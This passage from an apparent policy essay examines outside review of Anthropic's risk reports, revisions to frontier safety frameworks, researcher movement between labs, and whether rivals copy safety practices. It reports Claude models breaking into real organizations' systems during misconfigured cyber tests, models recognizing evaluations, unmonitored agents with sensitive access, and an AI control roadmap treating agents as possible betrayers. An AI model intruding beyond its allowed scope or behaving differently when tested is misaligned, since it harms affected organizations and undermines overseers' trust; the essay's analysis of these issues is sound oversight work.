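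The difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at two. The policy also counts an imminent doubling, so Anthropic, which measured 1.97 in July and expected to speed up, had good reason to say that it might have reached the threshold. Its public statement was defensible as a summary of its best estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold, or that its own staff thought the company might have crossed it.

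Access also gave METR information about models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa reports that METR received the models' benchmark scores, internal data on training, and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR could therefore track progress inside the company, where a new model may be helping with research long before customers hear of it. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

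### Limits of inside access

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR could only indicate where the gaps affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The public now had to trust METR as well as Anthropic, though METR had no product to sell.

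The terms of access also matter. For the October review, Anthropic could have redacted any passage or blocked publication. It did neither, and METR said so. But if Anthropic had blocked a very critical review, the public might never have learned that the review existed, and so couldn't have treated the failure to publish it as a bad sign.

Anthropic has since given up some of this control. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

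In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that arrangements like this are close to worthless because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

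METR's record is some evidence against the charge of bias, since it rejected Anthropic's argument in May and contradicted the company on a sensitive number in November. Nobody knows whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it stop anything, and Anthropic can end METR's reviews.

A reviewer also depends on the company knowing what is in its own records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner's setup had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000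 transcripts but left out some it should have included. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident.

Preparing for an outside reviewer thus led Anthropic to find something its own search had missed. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other cases as serious. However, the fourth incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, neither organization knew about the incident.

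### Revisions that followed criticism

Anthropic says readers prompted one revision of its policy by pointing out two unclear passages. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.1 followed on 2 April. One of the passages concerned the company's freedom to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic says it already had this freedom, and the policy now states it more clearly.

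The other passage defined the threshold for automated research. It referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either that models' capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the change didn't significantly affect the policy's substance.

The choice mattered in practice, though, because under the second meaning Anthropic would probably have had to admit much sooner that it had crossed the threshold. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, although self-reported speed is very weak evidence of productivity. METR, meanwhile, estimated that models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

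Version 3.2 followed four weeks later. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. Critics had warned since the 2025 pilot that a company could pick a friendly reviewer. The change addresses that concern, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the criticism influenced it.

METR's reviews have had more visible effects, at least on the text of the reports. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic and METR each revised their drafts several times. After METR reviewed the first version of the Opus 4.6 report in February, Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Anthropic also planned changes to its February risk report in response to METR's May review (METR, 2026). METR read the planned changes and still thought the argument inadequate, which suggests that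 better wording couldn't make up for the missing evidence.

In March, METR disagreed with Anthropic about how often models recognize tests. By August, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that models might do so more often than it believed. On 5 November, METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold for automated research, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. The timing suggests that METR's review may have helped, but Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models, so it didn't concede that its August report had been wrong.

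At least one sceptic has also come to see value in risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found much that was new in the August edition, including an admission that Anthropic had run unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources and without monitoring. Outsiders hadn't known about this, so they could hardly have criticized it earlier.

### Criticism that companies rejected or ignored

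Developers have been much less willing to restore commitments they have dropped. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied at length and agreed that the company could have handled three of the issues better. One concerned a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on the misconfigured tests and denied that the break-ins were evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin, the company later retreated from this position.

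Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own, and had written a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both decisions by saying the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, such as arguing for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. The list is evidence about the company's motives, but it doesn't address the complaint about internal models.

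Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the February rewrite had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expected the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's panel wanted Anthropic to restore the pause commitment and use numerical thresholds tied to risk. Anthropic has not restored the commitment, and several of its thresholds still depend on judgment.

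The panel also wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework still let leadership do so when OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. Constantin says the Hugging Face breach and Astra's skill at cyberattacks prompted the rewrite. The institute had finished collecting evidence in early June, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the breach either.

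The law has also led companies to change their plans where criticism alone had not. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

Companies also revise rules that they find hard to follow. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 protections, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both changes with an explanation, so critics could object, but only after the changes had taken effect.

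## Do published plans affect where researchers choose to work?

Researchers have more leverage over a developer than outside critics who grade it, because the developer needs people who know how to build frontier models and there aren't many of them. A published plan tells these people what they would be helping to build and what rules the company says it will follow. If enough of them care about safety and prefer one company's plan, the other companies will lose candidates, which gives them a reason to improve their own plans even if no law or customer requires it.

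The incentive is limited because a company can also pay people to overlook a plan they dislike. Suppose it wants 50 researchers who would each need an extra $1 million a year to work under a plan they distrust. A plan they trusted would save the company $50 million a year. It might well be able to publish a framework or enlarge a safety team for less than that, but delaying an important model for months could cost far more. And some researchers want to work wherever AI is advancing fastest, so a company that promised to slow down could lose candidates as well as gain them.

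### Amodei's account of recruitment

In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When recruits accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes a blunter version: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it."

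Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since each company acts in its own interest and nobody has to direct the result. He also admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over others but speeds the field up.

The claim comes from a chief executive with an obvious interest in it, and his account doesn't name any of the practices or companies. He is well placed to hear why people join Anthropic, but he can see much less of why a rival changes its policy. The rival may also doubt what candidates tell it. A candidate who turns down a good offer gives something up, so the refusal is hard to fake, but the stated reason is not. A recruit who came for the shares can easily tell a new boss that one of the company's practices was the reason.

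Anthropic could use its own records to test whether practices attract people. It could ask candidates why they want to join before they talk to Amodei, and compare the pay and equity in their competing offers. It could also check what happened after February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. If candidates choose employers by their plans, acceptance of its offers should have fallen more among safety researchers than among, say, accountants. Testing the effect on rivals would take information from them, such as whether they were quicker to adopt practices that candidates had mentioned. Amodei offers no figures for either effect.

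### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI made researchers an unusually concrete promise when it pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Computing power determines which experiments people can run on large models, so the pledge concerned researchers' working conditions as well as the company's priorities.

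Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that 20% was "not a small amount". He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). So at first, the new team was mostly people who already worked at OpenAI. It is unknown how many outsiders the pledge attracted.

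Less than a year later the team was gone, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that it had never received the promised computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less than 20%, allocated through the ordinary budget that OpenAI revised each quarter. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

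One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. A researcher deciding whether to join couldn't have worked out how much OpenAI was offering.

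Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he then returned, while one said it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never came back to work. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. If that's right, the team's resources depended more on one senior person than on the public promise.

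Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week, complaining about computing power and the company's priorities. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people left on the team to other jobs. At least six more safety researchers had left other teams in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. Kahn took their statement to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones.

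Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his list of the work he planned to do there, which included automated alignment research, the central goal of OpenAI's plan. So Leike still believed in much of the plan he had helped write, and went to a competitor to pursue it once he no longer trusted OpenAI to support it.

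Others founded their own organizations instead of joining a similar rival developer. Sutskever co-founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence. According to *What should you do next?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report on where AI might be heading.

People who leave a company can warn candidates that it isn't following its plan. But OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused or broke it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

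The case is fairly good evidence that breaking a promise can lead a senior researcher to leave for a competitor. It is weaker evidence about the effect of plans in general, because the fight over Altman had also damaged trust. OpenAI also responded to the resignations by dissolving the team, when a company that feared losing more safety researchers might have given it the promised computing power.

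### Data on who moves where

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many people were still at each AI developer two years after joining. It also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

The newer data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left. The table lists these ratios beside SignalFire's retention figures.

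| Company | Staff still there after two years | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki also found that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

These figures fit the idea that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people, but faster growth could explain much of the difference. A fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses, whatever they think of its plans. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. If each company started a year with 100 people and lost 10, Anthropic would have to hire 162 people to grow at that rate, or about 16 for each departure, while DeepMind would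 have to hire 37, or about 4 for each departure.

Company size may also affect the ratios for moves between companies. If a company with 3,000 employees and one with 1,000 each lost 1% of their staff to the other, the smaller company would gain 30 people and lose 10 without being any more attractive. SignalFire doesn't say how many people its ratios are based on. It accepts that some of the movement was predictable, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff, but it still found the scale striking.

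The retention figures give the theory less support. DeepMind kept almost as many of its people as Anthropic did. That may partly reflect contracts, since Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep researchers by offering very high pay and using strict noncompete agreements, which restrict people from joining a competitor. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% refers to people hired between 2021 and early 2023. They all joined before the company published its first safety framework in September 2023, so the framework can't have attracted them, though it may have helped to keep them. SignalFire (2026) doesn't repeat the comparison, so it doesn't show whether retention changed after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

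Zeki's researchers think DeepMind may have put off people who wanted to do open research by tightening its rules on publishing papers. The rules included a six-month embargo on some sensitive work that competitors could have used, and DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened them. But a researcher can want to publish their own results without caring about an employer's safety plan.

### Pay, shares and colleagues

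SignalFire's May 2025 report attributed Anthropic's retention to the freedom it gives researchers, flexible working, career paths that don't push people into management, and Claude's popularity with engineers. It didn't mention safety. Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) credited the company's mission of making the transition to powerful AI safe. SignalFire prepared that article with Nick Lewis, who ran recruitment for Anthropic's commercial staff.

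Lewis said that Anthropic interviews every candidate about its values and rejects even very strong candidates who don't share them. Its employees therefore probably care about the mission, but people who receive offers are also unusually likely to want the job. Among technical candidates, 88% accepted their offers, compared with 95% of candidates for commercial roles such as sales. The lower rate among technical candidates would be surprising if safety plans were the main attraction, although engineers probably had more offers to choose from.

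Meta's recruitment campaign in the summer of 2025 came closer to separating pay from researchers' other reasons for choosing an employer. Meta offered some researchers enormous sums, and Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. According to OODA Loop, he claimed that employees were staying anyway. Those who turned down more money must have expected to gain something else by staying, but that could have been the rising value of their Anthropic shares. Fore reports that the company's stock market listing has since created hundreds of millionaires.

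Money also helped Meta recruit and keep engineers. *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (Semafor, 2025) reports that two engineers joined the company for each one who left over the previous year. Yet the Future of Life Institute has graded Meta's safety work well below Anthropic's.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, falling morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. People also follow colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system, AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him.

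### What people said when they moved or left

The few people who publicly explain why they changed jobs are an unusual group, and someone who left for several reasons may prefer to mention the most principled one. Many others give little explanation. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. At OpenAI, she had led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. Both jobs were in safety, so the move alone doesn't show whether she preferred Anthropic's plans, its pay or its people.

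Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards and resigned in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he had felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and intended to study poetry. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, which had little to do with catastrophic risk.

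Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and quit four months later, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to win the race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

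Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and that it isn't clear the company will find one at its current rate. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Since Hubinger doesn't think Anthropic has a complete plan, he must be staying for another reason, perhaps because he thinks he can help produce one or that other developers would do worse.

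Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer, joined Anthropic in October 2024 because of its stated purpose. He was attracted by the idea of putting very powerful AI in the hands of people who understood the risks and would make sacrifices to reduce them. He left in about September 2026 and explained why in a letter to former colleagues that became public in December. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that he still considers the founders' intentions sincere but is no longer sure the world is better off because Anthropic exists.

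Zarkesh argues that the idea that attracted him also drives the race, because getting ahead feels like a good deed to people who believe they will do more good than their rivals. He says it became very hard to win approval for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind, and easy to justify loosening a safety rule to keep up. In his account, the company first debated whether to work on making models more capable at all, later aimed to stay close to the frontier without advancing it, and now sees AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing.

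Other former employees describe similar disappointment. In October 2026, *New York* magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In its summary of the interviews, 不懂经 concludes that they had known about the dangers from the start, and that some had joined because of them, but that they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Their complaints varied, and included military work and loss of control over AI.

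Plans and missions therefore seem to matter to some researchers, both when they join a company and when they decide it hasn't kept its word. But a rival benefits only if it hires the researchers who leave. Sharma was leaving to study poetry, while Coxon urged researchers across the industry to rethink their work and "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). When people like this quit frontier development altogether, a better plan doesn't help a competitor recruit them, though their old employer still loses staff.

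### The dispute over career advice

Researchers who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether to work at frontier AI companies at all. The best-known guide, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says "it's complicated". The nonprofit substantially revised its advice in August 2024, explaining that events of the preceding year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024).

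80,000 Hours thinks the answer depends heavily on the job. It recommends considering roles aimed at reducing risk, such as alignment research and preventing the theft of model weights, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. These roles may also offer stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than are available elsewhere. Most other jobs, from training larger models to sales, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises against those unless the candidate trusts the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about them. A company's plans therefore matter most to people considering jobs outside safety.

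80,000 Hours tells candidates to judge a plan more by costly signals, such as large expenditures, than by company statements or employees' opinions. It expects most employees to be honest, but notes that companies tend to hire people who believe in them. It treats the Superalignment team's missing computing power as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than its public statements implied.

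The guide also rejects the common excuse that somebody else would take a harmful job anyway. A company makes an offer because it expects that person to do better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that it is short of talent. 80,000 Hours warns that company shares and social pressure can make it hard to leave, and recommends keeping enough savings to quit and enough friends outside the company to notice if one's views change.

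The advice draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers experts. Respondents gave opinions about what others should do, which doesn't establish how researchers actually choose between employers. 80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic.

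Some critics think that conscientious people shouldn't join AI developers at all. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no developer has described a workable way to align AI smarter than people and that their safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. The author doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, even one who resisted the company's incentives, and warns that confidentiality agreements might stop them from taking a useful discovery elsewhere. The author also expects an aligned superintelligence to require far more resources than one that merely works, while the leading developers spend mostly on building one that works. Because nobody knows when the models will become catastrophically dangerous, the author considers all of this work irresponsible on balance.

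Both sides could accept Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. 80,000 Hours can treat this as a reason to put capable safety researchers where the most advanced models are, while the critic sees it as a reason not to help build those models. They also disagree about how much safety staff can achieve, and the evidence is mixed. Karnofsky believes that, under pressure from a published policy, Anthropic's staff built classifiers that made its models harder to misuse. But OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it wanted, despite a public pledge and the support of a company co-founder.

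80,000 Hours now also advises people who already work at frontier developers. Its article *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and encourages them to use it. It reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a letter on pacing in July 2026, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies that October. These employees can press their own companies for a better plan without first finding a rival that has one.

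## When one developer publishes, do its rivals follow?

Anthropic believes its first safety framework encouraged a race to the top, mainly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The dates are consistent with this, but governments and outside researchers were asking developers for the same kind of document at the time, so a company could have published one without paying much attention to Anthropic.

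| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Britain holds its AI Safety Summit, having asked developers about their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (four more sign later) |
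| August 2024 | METR publishes its first comparison, covering three frameworks |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks |
| December 2025 | METR still counts twelve |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes a framework, bringing the total to at least thirteen |

### What the dates can show

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, so it had time to copy the idea. But both companies may have got it from METR, which introduced it in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic was the first to try it. Britain's request before the November summit gave developers another reason to write down their plans that autumn.

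Google DeepMind took eight months and published in the same month as the Seoul summit. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's approach as "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks. This acknowledges outside influence but doesn't single out a rival.

Most of the growth came after Seoul, where the signatories promised to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. The number of companies with a published framework rose from three to twelve in about seven months. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve counted above make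 up all twenty signatories, so METR had found no framework from a company that hadn't signed.

The pledge seems to have mattered more than rivalry for the nine companies that published after the first three. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies that were already willing to write a framework were probably more likely to sign. Anthropic may also have had an indirect effect, since governments could more easily ask for frameworks once a few companies had published examples.

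METR's count of developers with published frameworks didn't change between March and December 2025. If competition had put much pressure on the remaining developers, at least one of them would probably have published in those nine months. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### DeepSeek's framework

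DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and explains how it will assess them, reduce the risks and approve releases.

The policy also sets conditions for publishing the weights of DeepSeek's most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek often publishes its weights, and once it has, it can't recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so DeepSeek probably didn't take these conditions from Anthropic's framework.

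The four risks also suggest that DeepSeek drew on a source other than Anthropic, perhaps Europe's Code of Practice or a rival that had already borrowed from it. OpenAI lists nearly the same four in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for California and the European Union, and DeepSeek calls its subject "systemic risk", the term used in European law. Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, dropped its references to cyberattacks in February 2026, as Williams and Freund point out.

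Chinese regulation is a less obvious explanation for the choice of risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference, found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter. But Chinese regulators focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

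Western observers had expected Chinese companies to move sooner. In January 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) already described the two groups' promises as converging. Chinese companies have been slower to publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, as China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count includes years before any developer had a safety framework. Still, DeepSeek's policy would have to change its practice a great deal before outsiders could compare its safety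 with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Did the substance spread as well?

The frameworks are similar in content as well as in title. Several set a threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model could help someone with little training. In the version METR compared, Anthropic referred to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI describes a similar person as a "novice", and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory biology. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Magic also worry that a model could help experts develop new weapons.

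So many similar definitions probably have a common origin, which could be METR or the small group of specialists who advise on these risks. The definitions still differ in detail. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, while Meta asks how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta's test is harder to meet, because a model that is very useful to an attacker doesn't uniquely enable the attack if the attacker has other options.

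METR's comparison also records which parts each framework contains. The table gives four of them, as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Testing for a model's full ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
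| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

All twelve frameworks also describe some safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the text. These are easy to include because a company can describe them without saying when it would stop. Only half of the companies have all four parts in the table, the parts most likely to delay a product or reveal that a model is dangerous. METR records only whether a part is present, so a "yes" can cover anything from a detailed rule to a vague sentence. The table is also somewhat out of date, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later.

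SaferAI's scores are another reason to doubt that companies were copying each other's best ideas, because even the top scorer could have improved a good deal by borrowing from documents its rivals had already published.

Companies can also copy a document without doing what it describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI's implementation was still in progress, and the institute couldn't tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. Eight months later, the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

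Google DeepMind has made its framework more demanding in some respects. In April 2026, it added thresholds that models would reach earlier, for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also strengthened the security it recommends for models that could be misused, with measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock response to incidents. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff welcomes both changes but criticizes the company for not saying who can block a release.

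The same analysis notes that Google DeepMind issued a press release for every earlier version but not for this one. A company trying to outdo its rivals in public would normally advertise a stricter policy, so Google DeepMind may have cared more about managing its own risks or satisfying regulators.

### Who has copied risk reports and roadmaps?

Anthropic's risk reports and safety roadmap, introduced in February 2026, are a better test of whether rivals follow, because no international pledge required other developers to adopt them. Karnofsky hoped that people would compare companies' actual reports and encourage better ones.

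So far, there have been few reports to compare. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Google DeepMind didn't add similar reports in its April revision, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have adopted them since.

Rivals may already report some of the same information privately. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's reports broadly match what companies must tell California's officials every quarter and what they must put in their European safety reports. If so, rivals could publish a version of what they already submit with little work beyond editing. Their reluctance would then have more to do with exposure to criticism, lawsuits and competitors than with the effort required.

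Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap in June. According to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Control Roadmap* (2026), the company proposes treating AI agents like employees who might betray it, with several levels of safeguards and some AI systems monitoring others. The roadmap is narrower than Anthropic's, which Anthropic designed to cover security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. OpenAI's September proposal for documenting safety reasoning during training could be more demanding than a periodic report if the company adopts it fully. But OpenAI made the proposal after the Hugging Face breach, so it had reasons other than competition with Anthropic.

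One practice that did spread was writing a separate compliance framework. OpenAI wrote one five months after Anthropic did. The GovAI analysis describes the separation as unnecessary and welcomes the fact that Google DeepMind hasn't followed. Companies can copy a competitor's way of limiting its legal obligations as easily as its safeguards.

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. But Anthropic can act on its promise only if it learns how well a rival's safeguards work, and few companies publish that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed thirteen developers and found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published evaluations of how effective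 their safeguards were.

### Are companies becoming more open?

If publication encouraged rivals to publish, companies should have disclosed more over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, provides a broader test of this. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item disclosed, such as the size of its training data, the computing power it used, and its tests for risks.

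The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The table shows results for five large companies that took part in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and the average company's report included previously unpublished information on nearly 17 of the 100 items. In 2025, the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the items and made several stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly.

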